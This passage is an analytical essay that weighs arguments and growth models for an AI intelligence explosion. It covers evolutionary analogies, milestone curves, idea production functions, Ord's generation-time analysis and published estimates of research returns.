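Economic history contains no example of minds getting better, so Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turns to human evolution to ask whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains by much the same methods throughout, so if each improvement had been far harder than the one before, the later steps should have taken far longer. But on his dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. He concludes that intelligence didn't get much harder to improve, and that a machine able to improve itself would do so faster and faster.

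Yudkowsky finds some support in the size of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor saving that energy, and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from this about how large the returns were. He also accepts that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains as such, since Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than we do.

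One objection is that years are a poor measure of evolutionary effort. As our ancestors came to compete through intelligence, selection on their brains probably became more intense, so the later improvements may have been harder than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky agrees that selection intensified, but replies that the returns can't have fallen very far. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and doing so takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. Mutations with much smaller benefits usually disappear, and spread even more slowly when they don't, so brain evolution would have almost stopped if only these had been available. This is a good reply, but it limits how small the reproductive benefit can have been, not how small the gain in intelligence was. Yudkowsky concedes that a small gain in intelligence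 could have brought a large reproductive benefit if our ancestors strongly preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer.

The whole argument rests on one species, which is a biased sample because nobody exists to study the planets where intelligence didn't evolve. Yudkowsky illustrates the bias with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes far longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. Similarly, the time a very improbable evolutionary step took doesn't show how hard it was. He thinks the evolution from *Australopithecus* to humans avoids this problem, because very improbable steps should be spread across the Earth's whole history and a few million years is too short for one.

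He also has to relate what was hard for evolution to what is hard for engineers. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, which engineers can make easily, and he argues that engineers should generally find things easier because they can plan ahead. But he notes that engineers have not yet built a machine that fully replicates itself, whereas evolution produced self-replicators early.

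The most important difference between human evolution and an intelligence explosion is that our ancestors never redesigned their own brains. Natural selection improved them, and it didn't become more effective as the brains improved. Human evolution is therefore evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence over one range, which is one part of Good's argument, but it includes no example of the feedback loop.

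### Milestones and S-curves

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil plots turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology, and argues that the gaps between them are shrinking towards a singularity. Roodman traces this method to the French writer François Meyer, who in 1947 drew a law of acceleration from four dates: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE.

Kurzweil took some of his data from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who disagrees with his conclusion. Modis had combined lists from thirteen sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis assumes the milestones are equally important and measures the complexity each one added by dividing 1 by the number of years until the next. A milestone followed by a 45-year gap scores about 0.022, and one followed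 by a 6.5-year gap scores about 0.154.

He then fits two curves to the scores. One is exponential, in line with Kurzweil's view. The other is based on a logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts like an exponential but slows down and levels off at a ceiling. The two fit about equally well, except that the exponential is too high for the most recent score. Their forecasts are very different:

| Next milestones | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
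|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis counts no new milestone since the 1990s, and concludes that the exponential trend has failed and change will now slow down. To his credit, he made dated predictions, which are rare in this field. But he also decides what counts as a milestone. He says nothing since then compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, while an admirer of modern AI might count deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, and reach a different conclusion. Recent milestones are also hard to judge because people often recognise a turning point only decades later.

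The same problem affects the whole list. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so any list they compile will be crowded towards the end, whether or not change has accelerated. Using thirteen sources doesn't remove this bias if their authors all share it. The 28 points also come from a single history, and no known mechanism connects the formation of galaxies with the invention of the internet, so the trend gives no reason to expect the next point to fall on it.

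Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply S-curves to AI itself. They counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the running total with the sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of interest in AI. The sum fits better than a single exponential. The third wave reaches its midpoint in 2024, and they expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

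Their conclusion doesn't follow, because they count systems rather than measure what the systems can do. The number of well-known cars levelled off long before cars stopped improving. Their estimate of the timing is also unreliable, because they place the midpoint just after their last data point. An S-curve looks much like an exponential until it starts to bend, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from data collected before the bend.

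Their estimates also give some support to the other side, because a series of S-curves can accelerate as a whole even though each one levels off. The ceilings of the three waves are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, so the second wave was about four times as large as the first, and the third is about 26 times as large as the second. Someone who had fitted an S-curve to the second wave and expected AI to level off there would have missed nearly all the growth that followed.

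### Does science already improve itself?

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, and their numbers and computing power have grown exponentially. If feedback were enough to cause an explosion, scientific progress should have accelerated dramatically, but Chollet thinks its pace has stayed roughly constant. In his view, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years, because the early researchers in any field make the best discoveries.

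Chollet supports this with a toy simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort between 0 and 100 units. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each, and choose the set of remaining discoveries with the most total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline and infers that even exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress, and that a self-improving AI without such resources would stagnate.

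Chollet's numbers don't show an exponential decline. In an exponential decline, each score would be the same fraction of the one before, but the second score is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which is close to growth with the square root of total effort (801, 1,133 and 1,387). Under a square-root rule, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the rate, until the field runs out of discoveries. Under the same rule, an AI whose research speed was proportional to its total progress so far would improve at a steady pace, neither stagnating nor exploding. Chollet says he chose random numbers because he had no data. His simulation shows that returns can diminish, but not how fast they diminish in reality.

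The claim that progress is linear has some more recent support. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain, grows by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. This is better evidence than one scientist's impression of physics, though productivity measures what an economy does with knowledge, not how much scientists know.

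Computer chips are a counterexample to Chollet's argument. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's investment of money and labour in its chips grew exponentially, and that the chips improved exponentially at an even faster rate. How many cases support the argument therefore depends on which fields one counts and how one measures their progress. Progress can be hard to measure in a field like physics, where hardly anyone would know how to tell whether the field was twice as good in 1990 as in 1940.

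His analogy is still useful because science is a real feedback loop with centuries of history, and it shows that feedback alone isn't enough for an explosion. The main difference from AI is that scientists improve their tools and theories but not their brains. They also take decades to train, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers to run the copy. The analogy therefore leaves open whether these differences outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery.

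### Which past cases count?

These analogies give incompatible forecasts, and each starts from a choice of reference class. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson began debating how to make that choice.

Hanson defends the outside view, which means estimating an outcome from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. Psychologists have found that this often works. For example, people are usually too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and would predict better by recalling when they finished last year. Hanson applies the outside view to the singularity by using the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as past cases. From these he expects a new growth mode in which the economy takes between a week and a month to double. He distrusts theories built on quantities nobody has measured, and thinks new concepts should first be shown to work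 on familiar problems.

Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high. When policymakers allowed more inflation to lower unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to understand what causes a statistical pattern, because a new policy can change the pattern.

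Moore's law relates the number of transistors on a chip to calendar time, but Yudkowsky reads it as a record of how fast human engineers, thinking at human speed, could solve a series of problems. If AI engineers thought a million times faster, they would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and there would be little reason to expect the next doubling on the old schedule. They might have to wait for factories and experiments, but that is also a claim about what causes the trend, and extending the curve can't settle it.

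Yudkowsky also complains that people who take the outside view all choose different cases. Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, Hanson chooses economic transitions, and one online critic chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He accepts that past cases are good for predicting this year's Christmas shopping, because it closely resembles last year's. He expects them to predict badly when the new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other.

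This objection is sound, but his alternative has the problem that worried Hanson. Yudkowsky believes that improving the design of minds matters more than making them larger or faster, and that both matter more than increasing their number. He has no measurements of these effects, and he concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can easily go wrong.

The doomsday formula supports both of them. It failed because a cause of population growth changed, as Lucas would have warned. But von Foerster and his colleagues had also offered a plausible causal explanation, that cooperation makes larger populations grow faster, and their forecast still failed. A causal model is better than a trend alone only if someone has tested the causes separately.

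Yudkowsky's most practical suggestion is to look for a theory that explains the different rates at which chess programs, chips, brains and economies improved, instead of looking for the single right precedent. The theory's advocates should also say which histories would prove it wrong. Nobody has produced such a theory, but a forecaster can at least reject a model that fits one history and contradicts the others.

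### What remains useful

History shows that growth can change pace. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from thousands of years of slow growth would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues on these grounds that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase. This claim is modest and convincing. Extrapolating an acceleration is equally risky, since growth can also slow, as population growth did.

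Analogies can also suggest mechanisms to test. More people once produced more ideas, which helped feed more people, until falling birth rates broke the loop. Alexander suggests that AI might restore it by letting people turn money into researchers. A direct test would be to measure how much useful research an extra dollar of computing power buys.

Finally, analogies can supply a weak prior, a rough probability to start from before looking at direct evidence. This prior depends heavily on the method of counting. Two economic transitions in ten thousand years suggest about a 2% chance of another in any given century. Hanson measures the length of a growth mode by how much the economy grows rather than in years, and on that basis a new mode could well arrive within this century. Two transitions give little reason to trust either method over the other, and even modest direct evidence about AI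 research should outweigh both.

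## What can mathematical growth models show?

Historical analogies rarely come with a tested account of cause and effect. A growth model at least states its account explicitly, as equations for how fast AI improves given how good it already is and how much research goes into it. Anyone can reliably calculate what follows from the equations, but the equations themselves are assumptions, and a small change to them can turn an explosion into steady growth.

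### The idea production function

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technical progress in general. Economists call it an idea production function, because it gives the rate of progress from research effort and the level already reached. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency (the work AI does per unit of computing power), E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A:

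growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays constant, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

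A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Steady growth requires research effort to keep rising, at a rate that depends on the returns to that effort, r = λ/β. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles, but if r is 0.5, effort must double twice for efficiency to double once.

### Automation closes the loop

Full automation changes who does the research. Suppose a company keeps its computing power constant and runs AI researchers on it. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives:

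dA/dt = c × A^(1 + ε), where ε = λ − β

The constant c depends on how much computing power the company has. The exponent ε (epsilon) is the net result of two opposing effects. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the central values from GovAI's supplementary material, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The larger workforce then multiplies the speed of progress by 2.64, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

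In this model, r measures the size of the returns, which Good's argument left open. If r is above 1, ε is positive and each doubling comes faster than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

### When would the curve reach infinity?

The date follows from a little calculus. Write g for the growth rate of A, so that g = c × A^ε. While A grows at the rate g, A^ε grows at the rate ε × g, which means that dg/dt = ε × g². It follows that 1/g falls in a straight line, by exactly ε every month. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, so:

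time to blow-up = 1 ÷ (ε × g)

If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, g is 0.693 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.154 a month, and 1/g is about 6.5 months. The table shows the results for different values of ε. The last column uses the fact that the pace is proportional to A^ε.

| ε | Time until A is infinite | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
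| 0.2 | 32 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 65 months | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.01 | 54 years | 10^100-fold |
| 0 | never | the pace never changes |
| −0.1 | never | the pace halves in 65 months |

Small changes in the exponent ε greatly change the model's long-run forecast. At ε = 0.1 the model reaches infinity in 65 months, while at ε = −0.1 progress has slowed to half its present pace by then. After the first year, the two cases would still look fairly similar, with doubling times of 3.7 and 5.3 months.

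The last column shows that, with a small positive ε, software would have to improve ten billionfold before progress became ten times as fast. If software has less room for improvement than that, the model should fail long before its blow-up date. So r above 1 is not enough to guarantee a dramatic speed-up.

GovAI estimates that if r stayed at its estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This is the total time for nine doublings, the first taking 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before. Li and colleagues show that the infinite series adds up to 19 months, whereas the formula above gives 16.65. The formula's figure is lower because growth in the continuous equation speeds up during the first doubling, which takes only 3.9 months. Both calculations are reasonable interpretations of "doubling every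 4.5 months".

Knowing r is not enough to date the blow-up, because ε also depends on the sizes of λ and β. The value of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high, since economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, ε would be 0.14 and the blow-up would take about 47 months instead of 17. Researchers can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady past growth, which fits both dates equally well, so this is the identification problem again. The next section covers how researchers estimate these parameters.

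Uncertainty about ε also makes the average waiting time misleading. Li and colleagues prove that if ε might be arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait is infinite, even counting only the cases in which an explosion is certain. In their example, which uses a spread of values for r from one published estimate, an explosion follows in 74% of cases. The median wait among these is 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten.

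They also let breakthroughs arrive at random times, which affects when an explosion happens in their model but not whether it happens. If the exponents are known and each breakthrough doubles efficiency, 90% of explosions occur between about 10 and 32 months from the start, so the time to an explosion would be uncertain by about a factor of three even if ε were known exactly.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

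In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result comes from the choice of equation. Economists raise A to a power because it is convenient, but nothing about AI research requires a power.

He starts with a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be almost any function. The time A takes to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed, f(A). Adding up these times from today's level to infinity gives the time until blow-up, if the total is finite. The total is finite when f(A) = A², because each doubling takes half as long as the last, but infinite when f(A) = A, because every doubling takes equally long.

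The function f(A) = A × log(A) lies between these. Successive doublings of A then take time roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. A grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

Ord thinks this equation could describe real research. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with log(A) because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A × log(A). He admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicated work or ran out of easy ideas.

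The early part of a growth curve is a poor guide to how it ends, as the two columns below show. In both, efficiency initially grows at a rate of 0.154 a month. The growth rate is proportional to 1 + log(A) in one column and to A^0.3 in the other, where A is efficiency relative to today and log is the natural logarithm.

| Gain in efficiency | Logarithmic equation | Power equation, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
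| 1,000-fold | 13.4 months | 18.9 months |
| 1 million-fold | 17.5 months | 21.3 months |
| 1 trillion-fold | 21.8 months | 21.6 months |
| Infinite | never | 21.6 months |

The curve that never reaches infinity stays ahead of the one that does until both have grown several hundred billionfold. If growth stopped at a millionfold because software had reached its limits, the first curve would have produced the faster explosion.

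Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless researchers also know the form of the equation. A growth rate that rises by the same number of percentage points every month never produces a singularity, although someone used to the standard model would take the rising rate as a sign of one.

He also finds that putting a capability score on a logarithmic scale can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Only a score with a maximum, like the chess score described earlier, can hide one.

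### Generation time

The standard equation also treats feedback as continuous, as if every slight improvement in AI immediately sped up research. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. Listeners hardly notice steps that short, but one round of AI development can take months.

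Suppose every round takes three months and squares A. Starting from 10, A would be 100 after one round, then 10,000, then 100 million, and 10^16 after a year. This is far faster than exponential growth. But A would still be finite on every date, however large the improvement per round, because only four rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount.

A can reach infinity only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Solomonoff's computers, which double their own speed, meet it because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If round n instead takes 3/n months (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on), the generation time still shrinks towards zero, but the total time grows without limit and there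 is no singularity. The only other requirement is that A grows without limit, and adding the same small amount in every round is enough for that.

Real generation times seem unlikely to keep falling fast enough to meet the Zeno condition. Ord points out that feedback loops in AI take anywhere from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for developing a new way of making chips. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains if the rest stayed the same.

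He expects an explosion to have several phases. First, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes superexponential. Once they can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit. This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by a constant factor, which nobody has shown.

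Ord's mathematics is convincing, but whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast AI would improve over any period that people care about. Two of his examples show this. In the first loop, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches infinity in a finite time. But if both start with A = 1, A in the first loop is more than 600 digits long after just over two units of time. In the second, A is about 15 after 13.5 units and a million rounds, and it doesn't reach infinity until about 100 units have passed.

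### What a fixed delay does

Li and colleagues reach a similar result without dividing progress into rounds. They keep the idea production function but assume that better software enlarges the AI workforce only after a delay of D months, perhaps because training and deployment take that long. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on how good software is today. They prove that A then stays finite on every date, whatever the value of r.

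The reason is that for the next D months, the size of the workforce depends only on software that already exists, so it is finite. Because ideas get harder to find, a finite workforce can make only finite progress in that time. The same argument then applies to each D-month period that follows.

Even when a delay keeps growth from becoming infinite in finite time, it can still be fast enough to count as an explosion by any ordinary definition. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, if software went from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain in 6.4 months, it would reach a trillionfold gain in roughly the next 6.4 months.

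The proof also depends on all the feedback passing through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system with an additional, instantaneous channel. GovAI notes that training runs can take three months or more, but that developers can also improve the same model repeatedly after its main training. These improvements aren't instantaneous, but they could make the effective delay much shorter. The long-run growth rate of log A is inversely proportional to the delay. If most of the gains could come through a loop lasting one week, log A would eventually double about every two weeks.

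### How the choice of equation decides the outcome

Much older models show this sensitivity too. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg compares more than a dozen models by economists, computer scientists and others. Their conclusions differ widely, mainly because the modellers chose different equations.

Kurzweil first assumes that the speed of computers is proportional to the world's knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that speed, which makes growth exponential. He then adds computing resources that grow exponentially by themselves, and growth becomes doubly exponential. Sandberg asks why those resources shouldn't also grow faster as knowledge increases, since knowledge makes the economy richer. If they did, knowledge in the model would become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil's forecast of very fast but finite growth therefore depends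 on omitting this feedback, and he gives no clear reason for omitting it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec first assumed that computing speed rises exponentially with knowledge. If humans produce knowledge at a constant rate, this gives steady exponential growth in speed, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, the same assumption gives a singularity. Moravec decided this assumption was far too optimistic and tried weaker ones, many of which still gave a singularity.

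The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen ruled out an explosion by assumption rather than from data. They considered equations in which knowledge grows in proportion to some power of itself. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time, and that it approach zero in the infinite past without reaching zero on any date. Only exponential growth meets both requirements, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold for all time to be useful. He is right, since an equation could describe the next ten years well and fail in the eleventh.

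Sandberg also warns of the opposite bias, since people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit equations that contain one. Neither side can correct its bias by fitting its preferred curve more closely to the data.

Some assumptions in a growth model matter much less than the form of the equation. Changing a constant moves the date of the singularity, but the singularity can disappear altogether if an exponent changes slightly. In a fuller version of Solomonoff's model, money buys computing power, which adds AI researchers, who make computing cheaper. The singularity arrives in under five years with a high level of spending, and in between 21 and 22 years with a hundredth of that spending.

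Progress can seem sudden without accelerating. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below the human level. People notice differences between humans much more than differences between simpler systems, so they see almost no progress for decades and then a rapid jump past the human range. An observer could mistake this for an intelligence explosion, even though the machines contribute nothing to their own improvement.

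### More workers or better ones?

Even if the standard equation were correct, it would describe only part of what Good had in mind. A is the efficiency of AI that can already do research as well as humans, so a rise in A means more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He considers it a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more. Sandberg had earlier noted that few models described an intelligence explosion itself. He thought modelling one might be the hardest problem in the field, because it seems to require a way to bound what superhuman minds can do.

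*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes a step towards such a model. Tadepalli objects that in the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and instead divides research into many tasks. AI's capability is the share of these tasks it can do, and humans must do the rest. AI's efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

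An explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough, so the slower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks with very few resources, but research can go no faster than humans complete the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

In this model, an explosion can occur without full automation, as long as the human share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough. The speed required depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Suppose humans must still do 10% of the tasks. If no task can make up for another, research can never exceed ten times what the humans could produce alone, however cheap AI becomes. With Tadepalli's baseline degree of substitution, the limit is about 370 times. The degree of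 substitution therefore makes a large difference to the result, but the standard equation doesn't include it.

His model also has gaps. It leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for training and experiments, counting only what is needed to run them. It also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so the problem of the first-year students remains on a smaller scale.

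### What a model delivers

A growth model can establish conditional statements of the form "if research works like this, that will follow". Some of these are useful for policy. Li and colleagues ask what would happen if a company moved part of its AI workforce from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety. Under the standard equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, permanently moving half the workforce would only postpone the blow-up, from about 17 months to 44. To turn the explosion into exponential growth, the share moved would have to rise with capability, to 47% when AI was ten times as capable as today and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable. These percentages are only as reliable as the exponents used to calculate them, but the need for a rising share rather than a fixed one follows from the equation whenever r is above 1.

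Models are also useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a forecaster accepts the standard equation with ε = 0.39 but thinks software can become at most a hundred times more efficient. The pace can then rise by a factor of at most 100^0.39, or about six, so the forecaster can't also predict a tenfold acceleration from software alone. The equation can also be compared with the past. If r is 1.386 and efficiency has doubled steadily every 4.5 months, research effort must have doubled about every 6.2 months. If company records showed much slower growth in effort, either the equation or at least one of the numbers would be wrong.

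Finally, a model can show which measurements would be most valuable. Tadepalli ran his model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

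But a model can be used to rank only the quantities it contains. Tadepalli's equations don't include generation time, so his ranking leaves it out, although in Ord's analysis it determines whether a singularity is possible at all. To find out which equation applies to them, companies would have to record generation time as well as the quantities Tadepalli ranks.

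## Can the strength of the feedback loop be estimated?

In the standard growth model, full automation leads to an explosion only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Their central estimates are mostly above 1, but the error margins are so wide that r could easily be below 1. Others have tried to measure the loop as it works today, while humans still do much of the research, and found it too weak to sustain itself.

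### Two growth rates and a ratio

The simplest method follows from the idea production function, in which efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If that rate has been constant for years, E^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast. So λ times the growth rate of research effort (E) equals β times the growth rate of efficiency (A), and since r is λ/β:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

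Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this to AI companies with round numbers. They assume that better algorithms tripled efficiency every year, and that research effort, meaning the researchers and chips devoted to AI, roughly tripled too. Tripling in a year is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, so r is 1.10 ÷ 1.10 = 1, which is the threshold. If research effort had only doubled each year, it would have grown at a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, and r would have been about 1.58.

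Other published estimates of efficiency growth would change the answer a lot. The table shows the result of the same division for several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles yearly | r if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
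| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, largest models) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pre-training, an earlier estimate) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a later estimate) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

The tenfold figure is from Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). The rows cover different parts of AI development, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but anyone who wants a value for r has to choose one row.

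### Separating λ from β

The ratio gives only r. To estimate λ and β separately, researchers can take logarithms of the equation and fit it to past data by regression:

log(growth rate of A) = constant + λ log E − β log A

This works only if effort and efficiency sometimes grow at different speeds. Suppose both doubled every year for ten years. The growth rate of A would then be constant, and λ = β = 0.4 would fit the record exactly as well as λ = β = 1.4. This is the identification problem, and ten more years of the same steady growth wouldn't solve it. Researchers would need a period when the workforce suddenly grew or shrank, to see how much the pace of progress changed.

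*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys these methods and proposes two more, both of which treat progress as partly random. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. Bayesian estimation also uses a prior opinion about the parameters, which helps when data are scarce but makes the answer depend on that opinion.

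One case study is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency rose gradually between 2013 and 2024, with small fluctuations and one large jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Anyone who fitted a smooth curve to this history could mistake a single good idea for a lasting change in research productivity.

Better statistics can't make up for poor data. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that effort makes no difference. They report that often none of the available measures passes this test. Research presumably does matter, so the more likely explanation is that the data are too noisy or count the wrong people. But if we can't detect any effect of research in a dataset, we can hardly use it to tell whether r is 0.8 or 1.4.

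### Where 1.40 and 1.01 come from

GovAI's values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 are averages taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), which gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above 1. GovAI gives λ and β only as single values.

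These intervals are probably too narrow, since they allow for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the data measure the wrong thing. Ho and Whitfill say in their subtitle that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". A reader of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a 2025 post by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, similarly complains that people may mistake the formal presentation of crude estimates for evidence, which seems a fair warning about this whole literature.

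The literature is also small. Anson Ho co-wrote both the survey of methods and the estimates that GovAI uses. Parker Whitfill co-wrote those estimates and the more sceptical paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

Estimates of λ differ much more than those of r. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Erdil and colleagues' value for r of about 1.25, which is not far from GovAI's 1.39. But it sets λ to 0.4 and calculates a β of 0.32 from those two values. The difference between the exponents, ε, is then 0.08 instead of 0.39, so the blow-up is 81 months away instead of 17.

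### Efficiency is what is left over

Researchers infer software efficiency from how capable a model is and how much computing power its developer used to train it. They attribute any improvement that the computing power doesn't explain to better algorithms, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. This remainder also includes the effects of anything else the researchers leave out. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, for example, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data.

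To calculate the remainder, researchers need to know how capability depends on computing power. In the usual model, capability equals efficiency times training compute (the computing power used in training), so a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that this is wrong, because recent algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with a deliberately extreme alternative:

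capability = (efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller) × training compute

Suppose efficiency and training compute both rise from 10 to 100, and capability rises from 100 to 10,000. A researcher using the usual model divides capability by training compute and correctly concludes that algorithms became ten times better. Now suppose a company holds its training compute at 100 while AI researchers raise efficiency to a million, and capability stays at 10,000. The historical estimate of r would be accurate, but the software explosion it seemed to predict would not increase capability.

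A reasonable reply is that AI companies expected more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large models. If their computing power stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms and find them. Past data can't show whether they would succeed, because their computing power has never stopped growing.

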